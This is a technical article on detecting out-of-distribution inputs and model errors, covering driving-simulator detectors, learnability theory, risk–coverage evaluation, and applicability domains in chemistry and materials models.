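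Cai and Koutsoukos (2020) acknowledge this problem in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*. They tested martingales on an emergency braking system in CARLA, a driving simulator. A neural network estimated the distance to a stopped car from camera images, and a controller used the estimate to brake from 90–100 km/h. The training images had a rain setting between 0 and 20, but in 92 of 200 test episodes the rain gradually rose above 20. In one of them, the distance estimate was wrong by almost 11 metres and the car crashed.

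They built two detectors, both calibrated on 2,040 images:

- **Reconstruction error.** A variational autoencoder produces several variations of the current frame, and each gets a p-value according to how much it differs from the frame. A CUSUM test then accumulates the evidence over time.
- **Distance from a centre.** A network trained to map ordinary images close to one point gives each frame a single p-value. The martingale covers only the last 5 to 20 frames, a window short enough to treat the frames as roughly exchangeable.

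Both detectors caught all 92 rainy episodes and raised false alarms in at most 2 of the 108 ordinary ones. The average delay was between 12 and 21 frames, at 20 frames a second. The distance detector with a 20-frame window had no false alarms and a delay of 13 frames, in which a car at 95 km/h travels about 18 metres. This detector took about 2 milliseconds per frame. The autoencoder with 20 variations took 75 milliseconds, which is longer than the 50 milliseconds between frames.

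These good results come from tuning the alarm thresholds, not from the conformal guarantee. Cai and Koutsoukos searched for thresholds that kept the average delay below 25 frames, apparently using the same 200 episodes. The frames are also far from exchangeable, as one of the thresholds shows. With the 20-frame window, the distance detector raised an alarm when the logarithm of the capital passed 16, and still had one false alarm. If this is the natural logarithm, the capital had reached almost 9 million. Under exchangeability, the chance of that in any one window is below 1 in 8 million. Over 108 episodes of about 140 frames, the chance of even one false alarm would be less than 1 in 500.

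A safer approach is to calibrate on whole recordings. Engineers can run the detector on 99 ordinary drives, record its highest score in each, and set the threshold at the fifth highest of these maxima. If a new drive is exchangeable with the 99, the chance of any false alarm during it is at most 5%, however strongly its frames are correlated. The calibration drives need to be about as long as drives in service and cover the same mix of routes and weather.

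The comparison set also affects which changes a martingale can detect. *Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Latent Space of β-VAE for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) separates frames that are foreign to the training data from frames that differ from those just before them. A martingale that compares frames only with earlier ones in the same stream can detect fog rolling in, but not fog that was there from the start. *The Premise Is the Problem* examines another weak point, models that keep adapting while in use. If such a model also produces the scores, its changes can make the scores non-exchangeable.

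### The share of foreign inputs caught

None of these methods guarantees that the detector will catch foreign inputs. A score made of random numbers meets a 5% false-alarm target, but it also flags only 5% of foreign inputs. A low-likelihood alarm does even worse when a flow gives images of house numbers a higher likelihood than it gives its training data. The false-alarm rate is still correct, but the alarm catches almost none of the house numbers.

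A better score can help, but no score can work for every kind of foreign data. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) studied algorithms trained only on in-distribution examples. They call detection "learnable" for a collection of pairs of in-distribution and foreign sources if, as the training data grow, some algorithm's error approaches the best achievable at a rate that holds for every pair. They proved that detection isn't learnable when the collection includes every possible pair.

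This is because the two sources can overlap. Suppose 10% of ordinary images show night scenes and half of all inputs in service are foreign. If every foreign image is a night scene, flagging all night scenes is best, since it misjudges 5% of inputs and accepting them misjudges 50%. If every foreign image is an easily recognised daytime scene, flagging night scenes still misjudges 5% of inputs, but accepting them misjudges none. The training images are the same in both cases, so we can't tell from them which rule is better.

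Detection can be unlearnable even when the sources never produce the same input. Fang and colleagues proved this second impossibility result under mild conditions on the detectors an algorithm can choose from. For ordinary fully connected networks, detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images formally meet this condition, but there are far too many possible images for that to help. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) extended the impossibility results to AUROC, so the difficulty affects the ranking of inputs as well as the choice of threshold.

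### Assumptions that make detection possible

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* strengthened the second result. For sources with separate supports, detection remains impossible even if the algorithm can choose any detector and the amount of data it needs can vary between pairs of sources. If a share *π* of inputs is foreign, no algorithm can keep its expected error below *π*(1 − *π*) for every such pair. With 1 foreign input in 1,000, this bound is 0.0999%, just below the 0.1% error of a detector that never raises an alarm.

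The paper also shows which further assumptions make detection learnable:

| Assumption, besides separate supports | Learnable? | Can a sufficient sample size be fixed in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| The supports are more than a known distance *τ* apart | Yes | Yes, if the training support has a known maximum width |
| Either source has a density with a known degree of smoothness | Yes | Yes, under the same condition |
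| The training support is convex, in two or more dimensions | No | No |
| The training support is convex and the source has a density | Yes | No |

The second row justifies a simple distance detector. If every foreign input is more than *τ* from the training support, the detector can accept every input within *τ* of a training example and never accept a foreign one. More training data then reduces false alarms. In the third row, smoothness has a similar effect because it prevents a foreign source from concentrating its inputs very close to the training data.

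These assumptions are about out-of-distribution data, so the training set can't confirm them. They also depend on the features, because feature collapse can give different images similar features. When out-of-distribution images resemble the training images, the gap between them may be tiny to begin with.

An engineer can therefore guarantee the false-alarm rate but has to measure the catch rate separately for each kind of out-of-distribution input. Catching 92 out of 92 rainy episodes would put the miss rate below about 3.2% with 95% confidence, if the thresholds had been fixed beforehand. That bound would apply only to CARLA's gradually increasing rain, not to snow.

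## Test whether the flagged inputs are the ones the model gets wrong

Operators install a detector mainly to stop wrong answers. But a detector can separate out-of-distribution inputs from in-distribution ones perfectly and still miss most of the model's errors.

Suppose a model receives 1,000 inputs, of which 100 are foreign. It gets 40 of the foreign inputs wrong and makes another 45 mistakes on the 900 familiar ones. A perfect OOD detector flags exactly the 100 foreign inputs, so it catches 40 of the 85 errors, or 47%, and discards 60 correct answers. The error rate on the remaining answers is 5%, down from 8.5%. Another score might flag 100 inputs that include 60 of the errors, which would cut the rate to 2.8% even if the score did badly on an OOD benchmark.

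On such a benchmark, the perfect detector has an AUROC of 1 and an FPR95 of 0. But its failure AUROC is only 0.70. Failure AUROC is the chance that the detector scores a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random correct one, with ties counting as half.

### The case for counting errors

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that engineers should judge monitors by the model errors they catch, partly because there is no exact point at which an input becomes out-of-distribution. When they brightened CIFAR-10 test images in steps, one network's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then 55%, then 38%. Any cutoff on that scale would be arbitrary, but anyone with labels can check whether the model's answer is wrong.

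The experiments covered two networks and 27 out-of-distribution (OOD) datasets, for 54 scenarios. Each of the three training sets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and house numbers) was paired with three sets of new classes, three covariate shifts (brightness, blur and pixelation) and three kinds of adversarial attack. The first test simulated a perfect OOD detector by using the known origin of each image. Even on new classes, this detector caught a median of less than 93% of the model's errors. It caught a smaller share on covariate shifts and attacks, where it also rejected many correct answers.

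The 93% figure would be far lower in most real systems, because it depends on how common foreign inputs are. If a model errs on 5% of familiar inputs and half of all inputs belong to new classes, a perfect OOD detector catches 95% of the errors. If only 1 input in 100 belongs to a new class, the same detector catches only 17% of them.

Guérin and colleagues then compared six real monitors, using a statistical test across the 54 scenarios. The monitors ranked differently for detecting errors than for detecting foreign data. For example, the box test of Henzinger and colleagues clearly caught the largest share of errors, but this didn't show in the comparison on foreign data. For the other five monitors, the researchers used the threshold with the best F1 score (a balance of precision and recall) instead of fixing one in advance, so the results show what those monitors could achieve more than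 what an operator would get.

The opposite mismatch also occurs. *MOOD* (2026), a benchmark for predicting the properties of materials, reports that some detectors were close to guessing at recognising out-of-distribution materials but still ranked prediction errors better than chance in most settings.

Judging a monitor by the errors it catches also changes how to fit it. One of the networks misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images, and these tended to lie far from the rest of their class. When Guérin and colleagues left misclassified images out while fitting a simple box monitor, the average share of errors caught rose from 75% to 77%, and precision stayed at about 68%.

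### When a correct answer is luck

Discarding the 60 correct answers in the example may be reasonable. If nothing distinguishes them from the 40 wrong ones, accepting all 100 means accepting a 40% error rate, so an operator who tolerates 5% should reject them all.

Some of the 60 may also be right by accident. A network that recognises boats by the water around them will label an unfamiliar kind of ship correctly at sea and wrongly in dry dock. If the test set had only sea photographs, those answers would count as correct, and a monitor's flags on them would count as false alarms.

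Luck alone can't explain high accuracy on foreign images, though. Guessing among ten equally common classes is right 10% of the time, so a model that gets 60% right on a varied set of foreign images has learned something that also applies to them. Engineers can test this by measuring accuracy separately for each kind of shift, which is easier for whole batches than for single inputs.

A model can't correctly classify an input from a class it wasn't trained on, so rejecting that input never discards a correct answer. Guérin and colleagues accept this, and their perfect detector never rejected a correct answer on new classes. An OOD benchmark made of new classes is therefore useful, but it leaves out the model's errors on familiar inputs. The two sides disagree only about covariate shift, where the model may be right for good reasons.

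### Draw a risk–coverage curve

A risk–coverage curve shows how many errors remain as a model declines more inputs. Coverage is the share of inputs it answers, and selective risk is the error rate on those answers. To draw the curve, sort the inputs from most to least trusted, accept them one at a time and record the error rate after each. The area under the curve (AURC) is the average of these rates:

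AURC = (1/*N*) Σ *R_k*

where *R_k* is the error rate among the *k* most trusted inputs. Lower is better.

Suppose a model answers five inputs and the third and fifth most trusted answers are wrong. Counting answers from most to least trusted, the running error rates are 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4 and 2/5, which average to an AURC of 0.20. If the first and third answers swap places, so that the most trusted answer is wrong, the rates become 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 2/5, and the AURC more than doubles to 0.50.

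In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) consider this weighting excessive. They divide the number of accepted errors by the total number of inputs, *N*, instead of by the number accepted. The area under the new curve, the AUGRC, is the average share of inputs that end in an undetected error. In the example it rises only from 0.16 to 0.24. Switching to the AUGRC changed the ranking of 13 confidence scores on five of six datasets.

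An operator who must keep the error rate below a target may prefer a more direct measure, coverage at a given risk, which is the share of inputs the model can answer while staying below that target. *SIEVES* (2026), a paper on answering questions about images, reports this measure.

The test set should resemble what the model will meet. A practical procedure is:

1. **Mix the inputs.** Combine familiar inputs, shifted inputs from known classes and inputs from new classes, in roughly the proportions expected in service. If those are unknown, repeat the calculation for several plausible mixes.
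2. **Define a failure.** Count every wrong answer, and every accepted input from a new class. Don't count a correct answer under fog as a failure just because the fog is foreign.
3. **Fix the threshold** on separate data, before looking at the final test set.
4. **Report the outcome at that threshold.** Give the share of errors caught, the share of correct answers discarded and the error rate on accepted inputs, separately for each kind of input.
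5. **Compare with plain confidence.** Draw the curves for the model's own confidence, for the detector and for the two combined.

### How AUROC can mislead

AUROC doesn't show the effect of the threshold. In *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) object that benchmarks often set a separate threshold for each foreign dataset, whereas a deployed detector needs one threshold for everything. They tested ODIN, a score that rescales a network's outputs and slightly alters the input to sharpen the network's confidence. The table shows the share of foreign images that ODIN missed at two fixed thresholds. One threshold gave 5% false alarms on CIFAR-10. The other, tuned on CIFAR-100 as example foreign data, gave 20% false alarms.

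| Foreign dataset | AUROC | Missed, 5% false alarms | Missed, 20% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small ImageNet photographs | 0.991 | 4% | 0.5% |
| Photographs of scenes | 0.979 | 11% | 2% |
| House numbers | 0.899 | 51% | 17% |

The detector had an AUROC of 0.90, but at the stricter threshold it missed half of the house numbers. Even a perfect AUROC guarantees only that some threshold separates the two groups. If the groups' scores are close together, a slightly wrong threshold can misclassify many inputs.

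Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also found that researchers define FPR95 inconsistently. Some papers fix the share of familiar inputs accepted at 95%, as here, and others fix the share of foreign inputs caught at 95%. FPR95 values from different papers may therefore measure different things.

Failure AUROC does not measure how often the model is wrong. Suppose a model makes 100 errors, and a score separates them from its correct answers with a failure AUROC of 0.80. Retraining then adds 100 errors that are easier to detect, with an AUROC of 0.99. If the scores of the correct answers stay about the same, the combined AUROC rises to almost 0.90, even though the model now makes twice as many errors. Comparing detectors that alter the model therefore requires AURC or AUGRC, which account for accuracy.

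### Confidence fails in two directions

The usual confidence scores are the softmax baseline (the highest class probability) and the entropy of the class probabilities. Both are computed from the probabilities the model already outputs with every answer.

Li and colleagues object that confidence, like ensembles, reflects uncertainty about the label and not about the input's source. Many ImageNet photographs contain several objects, so more than one label is right. Models are less confident about these ordinary images, and confidence-based scores separated them from the new classes of ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Models were also as confident about unfamiliar photographs of striped textures as about familiar images, and detection there was close to guessing.

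Across 14 image networks, confidence-based scores accepted an average of over 60% of foreign images at the usual threshold, which accepts 95% of familiar ones (FPR95). A language model that judged whether one sentence follows from another was 96% accurate on familiar pairs, but accepted over 95% of the examples from one foreign dataset and over 92% from another.

These tests measure how well confidence detects foreign data, not how well it detects errors. Flagging an ambiguous photograph may be sensible if the model is more likely to get it wrong. SNLI, the first of the foreign text datasets, uses the same three answers as the training data, so the model may be right about many of the pairs it accepted. Accepting the striped textures is a failure by either standard, because no ImageNet label describes them.

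### Distance and confidence flag different inputs

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*, show that the best rule for rejecting errors differs from the best rule for rejecting foreign inputs. To limit errors, a model should answer only when

max over *y* of *P(y|x)* ≥ 1 − *c*

where *c* is the cost of declining an input, relative to a cost of 1 for an error. To exclude foreign inputs, it should answer only when

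*p(x)* / *q(x)* > *π* / (1 − *π*)

where *p* and *q* are the densities of familiar and foreign inputs and *π* is the share that are foreign.

For example, suppose two equally common classes lie on a line, centred on −2 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 1. At 0, both classes are equally likely, so any answer is wrong half the time. At 4, the chance of error is about 1 in 9 million. Both points are two standard deviations from the nearest class mean, so a distance score is the same for both, while confidence separates them. At 8, the model's confidence is even higher, but the point is six standard deviations from the nearest class mean, so it probably belongs to neither class, and only the distance score would flag it.

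In experiments, scores designed to detect foreign data were usually worse than plain confidence at ranking errors. On one CIFAR-100 network, Zhu and colleagues measured a failure AUROC of 0.85 for confidence, 0.77 for the energy score (a summary of the network's raw outputs) and 0.69 for ODIN. In an earlier benchmark, *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022), Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues criticized four research fields for testing their methods of catching a classifier's failures in incompatible ways. They compared methods from all four by AURC on corrupted images, unfamiliar subtypes of known classes and entirely new classes, and found that the softmax baseline did best overall.

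Feature distances can do much worse. In *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, Shin and Kim (2026) tested ImageNet classifiers on images that were corrupted, unusually difficult or drawn in other styles, all from known classes. The table gives failure AUROC averaged over 77 such datasets. The last row is their method, which combines confidence and distance.

| Score | Vision transformer | ConvNeXt | EfficientNet |
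|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.854 | 0.853 | 0.832 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.423 | 0.807 | 0.776 |
| Mahalanobis, normalised | 0.456 | 0.802 | 0.786 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.504 | 0.822 | 0.802 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.494 | 0.525 | 0.684 |
| ViM | 0.707 | 0.776 | 0.754 |
| CANARY | 0.855 | 0.858 | 0.841 |

The normalised Mahalanobis score, a sensible first choice for detecting foreign images, was worse than guessing at finding this transformer's errors.

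### Adding distance to confidence

CANARY first removes the main directions in which the training features vary, because these mostly separate the classes and confidence already reflects them. In the remaining directions, it measures the distance to the 100th nearest training example of the predicted class. It then converts the distance and the confidence to a common scale and takes a weighted sum of their logarithms, with the weights chosen on ordinary validation images. Confidence received between 70% and 95% of the total weight.

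CANARY matched or beat confidence in 382 of 385 tests on five networks, as measured by a version of AURC that corrects for accuracy. The gains were small and depended on how well confidence already worked. The failure AUROC rose by less than 0.001 on the transformer and by about 0.009 on EfficientNet, where confidence was weakest. CANARY also can't help when a shifted image looks entirely typical of the wrong class.

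A careless combination of scores can detect errors less well than confidence alone. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and used logistic regression to combine confidence, entropy and the distance to the predicted class's mean. The AUROC for detecting errors was 0.923 for confidence, 0.822 for distance and 0.881 for the combination. Among the 5,000 answers ranked most trustworthy by each score, 8 were wrong for confidence, 48 for distance and 34 for the combination. The test used one training run, a very simple distance and no shifted images, so it is weak evidence about better distances or out-of-distribution data.

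Gogulapati also shows how to set a threshold that limits the error rate. For each candidate threshold, the method counts the labelled calibration inputs it accepts and the errors among them, then computes an upper confidence limit on the true error rate. It chooses the threshold that accepts the most inputs while keeping this limit below the target error rate. With entropy as the score, one threshold accepted 846 of 1,000 calibration images, with 15 errors. The observed error rate was 1.8%, but the upper limit was 4.0% because it had to hold for 315 candidate rules at once.

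| Score | Test images answered, 5% target | Observed error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 84.8% | 2.05% |
| Distance | 62.0% | 1.65% |
| Confidence, entropy and distance | 80.6% | 2.21% |

With only 250 calibration images, a threshold on entropy could still meet the target on 71% of test images, but no threshold on the distance or on the three-part combination could. A poorer ranking is therefore a bigger disadvantage when labels are scarce. The limit holds only while new inputs come from the same source as the calibration images.

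### Judging errors and foreign inputs together

In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) set separate thresholds for an OOD score and a confidence score, and their system answers only if an input passes both. They test it on familiar images mixed with images from new classes. They count misclassified familiar images as failures, along with every image from a new class that the system accepts.

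Coverage here means the share of familiar images accepted. With two thresholds, many pairs give the same coverage, so the paper's version of AURC takes the lowest risk among those pairs. The table gives AURC on near data, then on far data. The columns can't be compared with one another because the foreign images differ in number and difficulty.

| Score | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | ImageNet, vision transformer |
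|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.203 / 0.368 | 0.241 / 0.098 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.221 / 0.347 | 0.261 / 0.103 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.340 / 0.465 | 0.252 / 0.099 |
| Confidence and nearest neighbour | 0.197 / 0.335 | 0.229 / 0.079 |
| Confidence and Mahalanobis | 0.202 / 0.355 | 0.226 / 0.077 |

Adding a distance score to confidence cut the AURC by up to 6% on near data and 21% on far data. Part of this gain is guaranteed because the calculation picks the best threshold pairs on the test data and can always ignore one score.

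A smaller experiment removes that advantage. Li, Sha and colleagues chose thresholds with CIFAR-10 as the foreign data, then tested them on handwritten digits. Their OOD score was ReAct, which clips unusually high activations. They measured F1, which balances the share of accepted inputs that the system gets right against the share of familiar inputs that it accepts and gets right. Confidence alone scored 24.4, ReAct alone 24.9 and the pair 26.0. Combining the scores helped, but less than choosing thresholds on the digits themselves, which would have raised the pair's F1 to 31.9.

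They also found that a training method can help with one task and hurt the other. Compared with ordinary training, CutMix, which pastes parts of training images into one another, made a CIFAR-100 network better at detecting digits but made its confidence worse at ranking its errors. Ordinary training scored better on the joint measure.

The paper's own training recipe, SURE+, combines heavily altered training images, a training method that favours stable solutions and an average of the weights over time. On CIFAR-100, it raised accuracy from 77.3% to 81.7% and cut the near AURC with confidence alone from 0.202 to 0.173, far more than adding a distance score had. On ImageNet with DINOv3, a large pretrained transformer, adding a second score helped more than SURE+ did. Adding ReAct to ordinary fine-tuning cut the near AURC from 0.168 to 0.146, while SURE+ with confidence alone reached 0.156.

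### Medical images

A detector that recognises unusual scans may still miss the ones a model misreads. In the chest X-ray tests described earlier, distance at the best layer had an AUROC of 0.75 for detecting scans with pacemakers. That figure doesn't show how many of those scans the classifier got wrong, and a pacemaker may not affect the diagnosis.

Bernhardt and colleagues studied failure detection on medical images in 2022 and found, according to Li, Sha and colleagues, that better OOD detection doesn't necessarily improve error detection. Plain confidence did best overall in the benchmark by Jaeger and colleagues, which included a set of tissue images.

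Risk–coverage curves also depend on the mix of test images. *MARVEL* (2026) draws them for images of retinas, skin and bowel tissue, using equal numbers of familiar and foreign images. A perfect detector accepts all the familiar images first, so it reaches 50% coverage before accepting a foreign one. At 80% coverage, 30 of every 80 accepted images must be foreign, which puts the risk at 37.5% or more. In a clinic where 2% of scans are foreign, a perfect detector could accept 80% of scans without accepting any foreign ones. Readers can therefore use such curves to compare detectors, but not to predict a clinic's error rate.

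*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) uses a design better suited to the clinical question. It starts with the model's confidence combined with a measure of how much the answer changes when the image is slightly altered. It then adds a score from saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a scan that influenced the answer, and measures the change in failure AUROC and AURC. The same test would show whether a distance score helps find misread scans.

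### When a distance score is worth adding

The model's confidence should be the starting point when inputs come from known classes, even under moderate covariate shift. A distance score is most likely to help when new classes or very different inputs are common enough to cause a substantial share of the errors, because a model can be confident about such inputs. It may also help when confidence separates the model's errors from its correct predictions poorly, provided the distance captures information that confidence doesn't.

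In both cases, the distance score should supplement confidence, not replace it. An engineer can set both thresholds on validation data, then test them on a separate mixed set and keep the distance score only if it lowers the error rate at the required coverage. For foreign images that closely resemble the training data, the gain may be too small to justify the extra false alarms.

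## Test whether error grows with distance in scientific models

In the image tests above, distance from the training data was often a poor guide to which images a classifier would get wrong. Chemists, whose models mostly predict quantities such as toxicity, have long assumed that error grows with distance, and regulators have written a version of this assumption into their rules. Chemists call the region covered by a model's training data its applicability domain.

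### How chemists draw the domain

A quantitative structure–activity relationship (QSAR) predicts a chemical's properties from descriptors, which are numbers computed from its structure, such as its molecular weight. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) agreed on five principles for judging these models. The third, in its *Principles for the Validation, for Regulatory Purposes, of (Quantitative) Structure-Activity Relationship Models* (2004), is that a model should have "a defined domain of applicability", because every QSAR works only for certain structures, properties and mechanisms of action.

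In its guidance on the principles, the OECD (2007) gives the example of a model that predicts the narcotic effect of alcohols from their molecular weight and is trained on ethanol, propanol, butanol, hexanol and heptanol. Pentanol is inside the domain because its weight lies between those of butanol and hexanol. Methanol is lighter than any training example and octanol is heavier, so both are outside.

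With several descriptors, chemists can use the range checks and convex hulls described earlier. Another common measure is leverage:

*h(x)* = *x*ᵀ(*X*ᵀ*X*)⁻¹*x*

Here *x* contains the new chemical's descriptors and a constant 1, and *X* has one such row for each training chemical. Leverage grows with distance from the centre of the training set. The usual warning value is 3*p*/*n*, where *n* is the number of training chemicals and *p* is the number of descriptors plus one. The guidance gives the example of a fish-toxicity model with 86 training chemicals and one descriptor, so the warning value is 6/86, or about 0.07. With one descriptor, *h* = (1 + *z*²)/*n*, where *z* is how many standard deviations the new chemical's descriptor is from the training mean, so a chemical reaches the warning value at about 2.2 standard deviations.

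Chemists also compare structures directly. The Tanimoto similarity of two molecules is the number of structural fragments they share divided by the number found in either. If one molecule has ten fragments, another has eight and they share six, their similarity is 6/12 = 0.5. A model's domain can include every molecule that is similar enough to its nearest training molecule. The result depends on the choice of fragments, and the OECD warns that two molecules with a similarity of 0.8 under one set may not look similar under another. *SbD4Skin by EosCloud*, which predicts skin toxicity, uses Tanimoto similarity for models based on fragments and distance from the centre of the training data for models based on descriptors. The distance limit is that of the farthest training compound, so a single outlier can enlarge the domain.

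### Evidence that error rises with distance

In an early study, published in 2004, Sheridan and colleagues at the drug company Merck ran cross-validation on 20 of the company's own activity datasets to look for measures that separated accurate predictions from inaccurate ones. The two useful measures were a molecule's similarity to its nearest training molecule and the number of training molecules above a chosen similarity to it. Molecules with closer or more numerous neighbours had lower errors, whichever type of model or descriptor the researchers used. The trend was weaker for many of the more diverse training sets.

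*An Explainable Machine Learning-Based QSAR Framework for Predicting Thrombin Inhibitory Activity* describes a model that predicts how strongly compounds block thrombin, an enzyme involved in blood clotting. Its test set has 1,038 compounds, separated from the development data by core structure. R², the share of the variation in activity that the model explains, was 0.26 for the least similar quarter of these compounds and 0.49, 0.73 and 0.75 for the increasingly similar quarters. For the 76 compounds outside the applicability domain, R² was about zero, so the model did no better than predicting their average. R² also depends on how much the true activities vary within each group, so comparing the errors themselves would be cleaner.

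The boundary in that study depended only on distance and was set at three standard deviations above the average nearest-neighbour distance, so about 180 compounds in the poorly predicted first quarter were still inside the domain.

### Set the boundary from measured error

Schultz, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models*, use errors on held-out data to place the boundary. Their procedure for materials models works as follows:

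1. **Measure dissimilarity.** Rescale the features, fit a kernel density estimate to the training data, and compute *d(x)* = 1 − *density(x)* / *highest density at any training point*. A point with a quarter of the highest density has *d* = 0.75. The kernels have a limited width, so a point beyond the reach of all of them has *d* = 1.
2. **Create unfamiliar test data.** Ordinary cross-validation mostly produces test points close to the training data. To get distant ones as well, group the data into two or three clusters and leave out a whole cluster at a time. Resample within the clusters to produce many such splits.
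3. **Record the results.** For every held-out point, save *d*, the prediction error and the model's own estimate of its uncertainty.
4. **Sort into bins.** Pool the points and divide them by *d* into ten bins of roughly equal size.
5. **Label each bin.** Divide its root-mean-square error by the standard deviation of the training values. A ratio of 1 is what a model would score by always predicting the mean, so bins below 1 are inside the domain.
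6. **Choose the threshold** on *d* that best separates the two kinds of bin.

A second boundary uses the same bins to show where the uncertainty estimates stop being useful. If these estimates are right, the error divided by the estimated uncertainty should follow a standard normal distribution. The miscalibration area is the area between the observed and expected cumulative distributions of this ratio. A bin is inside the boundary if its miscalibration area is smaller than that of a naive model that always predicts the mean and uses the overall standard deviation as its uncertainty.

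Schultz and colleagues tested four types of model on five datasets, including steel strength and superconductors. In 16 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, a threshold on *d* perfectly separated the low-error bins from the high-error ones. For a random forest predicting steel strength, the three bins above *d* = 0.85 had ratios above 1, and all the other bins had ratios below 1. A threshold perfectly separated bins with low miscalibration from those with high miscalibration in only nine of the 20 combinations.

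These scores are inflated because the same few bins served both to choose the threshold and to test it, an overfitting risk that Schultz and colleagues acknowledge. Single predictions are a harder test. In seven of the 20 combinations, the threshold with the best F1 score accepted almost every prediction, although between 26% and 51% of them had errors above the cut-off. The method also allows users to fix the required precision first and then accept as many inputs as possible, which is safer.

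A ratio of 1 is also a very lenient limit, since a model at that level is useless. On synthetic data, Schultz and colleagues tightened the limit for single errors to a quarter of its original value, which moved the threshold on *d* from 1.00 to 0.74. Distance could identify poor predictions but not nearly perfect ones, since only 19% of the accepted predictions met the limit when it was set to a hundredth of its original value.

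The method also needs data that form distinct clusters, and it worked slightly worse with more than about 50 features. Schultz and colleagues tested it only on tables of numbers. *Machine Learning Materials Properties with Accurate Predictions* (2024) has since added both boundaries to online models for 33 properties.

### Why the link can be tighter than for images

Many physical properties change smoothly with the inputs, which limits how fast the error can grow. Let *f* be the model, *Ω* the true relationship and *x*₀ the nearest training example. If *f* and *Ω* change by at most *L_f* and *L_Ω* per unit of distance, then

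|*f(x)* − *Ω(x)*| ≤ |*f(x*₀*)* − *Ω(x*₀*)*| + (*L_f* + *L_Ω*) ‖*x* − *x*₀‖

If the error is 0.1 at the training example and both rates are 0.5, the error is at most 0.4 at a distance of 0.3 and at most 2.1 at a distance of 2. The actual error may be much smaller, so distance gives only an upper limit.

The descriptors also help distance track error, because chemists often choose ones that theory links to the property being predicted, whereas an image classifier's features are whatever separated its training classes. Numerical predictions can also be wrong by different amounts, while a classifier's answer is either right or wrong, so average errors across distance bins can show a gradual rise.

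The bound is of little use at an activity cliff, where a small change in structure causes a large change in effect and *L_Ω* is very large. The OECD guidance gives the example of aliphatic esters, which act on fish as narcotics. Adding a halogen atom to a hydrocarbon chain doesn't normally change this mechanism. But if the halogen is next to the ester's carbonyl group, the molecule reacts with large biological molecules and becomes far more toxic. The two versions would be close neighbours by most measures of similarity. Consistent with this, Sheridan and colleagues found that similarity predicted accuracy better in datasets where similar molecules had similar activities.

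Regulators have adjusted to this. Under the OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023), they assess individual predictions as well as the model, and check separately whether each prediction is within the applicability domain and whether it is reliable.

### Where distance and ensemble spread fail

Neural interatomic potentials predict the energy of a group of atoms and the forces on them, replacing slow quantum-mechanical calculations. The target is mostly smooth, but the network usually learns the features, as in image models.

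*Towards Out-of-Distribution Uncertainty Quantification for Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials via Pre-Training* (Schmid, Setzer and Scheurer, 2026) compares distance with two estimators trained on the same features. One is a small network that predicts the variance of the error, and the other uses the disagreement among several small prediction heads. The table shows the rank correlation between each estimate and the actual error on held-out materials. The last two columns give the number of datasets with a negative correlation, out of seven foreign datasets on molecules attaching to surfaces.

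| Estimator | Held-out materials | Negative, less training data | Negative, more training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance to nearest neighbours | 0.20 to 0.26 | 3 of 7 | 1 of 7 |
| Predicted variance | 0.45 to 0.63 | 4 of 7 | 1 of 7 |
| Disagreement among heads | 0.41 to 0.64 | 4 of 7 | 1 of 7 |

Distance was clearly the weakest estimator on familiar materials, but on unfamiliar ones the trained estimators failed about as often as distance did. An estimate that correlates negatively with error is worse than no estimate, because it tends to rank the worst predictions as the safest. Distance also performed close to chance at detecting when a potential had put a molecule in the wrong place on a surface. Schmid and colleagues explain that a misplaced molecule probably has the same nearest neighbours in the training data as a correctly placed one.

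Ensembles have a similar problem. In *Knowing when to trust machine-learned interatomic potentials*, Mehdi, Cho and Isayev (2026) tested four potentials on 3.76 million held-out molecules and found a rank correlation of only 0.229 between their spread and the error. Flagging the half with the larger spread as unreliable classified 57.6% of predictions correctly, while calling every prediction reliable would have scored 60%. But flagging a random half would have scored 50%, so the spread did contain some information. A small classifier trained on measured errors reached 71.6%.

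The spread of an ensemble's predictions can even shrink as the error grows. In *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials*, Kurniawan, Wen and colleagues (2025) built 100-model ensembles in four ways and tested them on stretched and compressed graphene, graphite and diamond. As the atoms moved beyond the spacings in the training data, the spread rose at first, then levelled off or fell while the error kept increasing. In a two-dimensional projection of the descriptors, the strongly compressed graphene and graphite lay outside the main cluster of training data, so a distance score might have flagged errors that the ensemble spread did not.

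A score that ranks errors well can also fail because its threshold is badly placed. Shuang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Model Accuracy and Data Heterogeneity Shape Uncertainty Quantification*, trained tungsten potentials on 30 slightly deformed crystals and 30 small spheres, then tested them on entirely different structures. Ensemble spread correlated strongly with the force errors, but its threshold flagged only 0.076% of the test structures. The spheres had much larger errors than the crystals, and a single threshold covering both was far too high. A score based on how far a structure's features extend beyond the training set flagged 75.4%, but it correlated less well with the errors. Shuang and colleagues improved detection by dividing the training data into clusters and computing this score within each one.

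### Run the simulation forward and back

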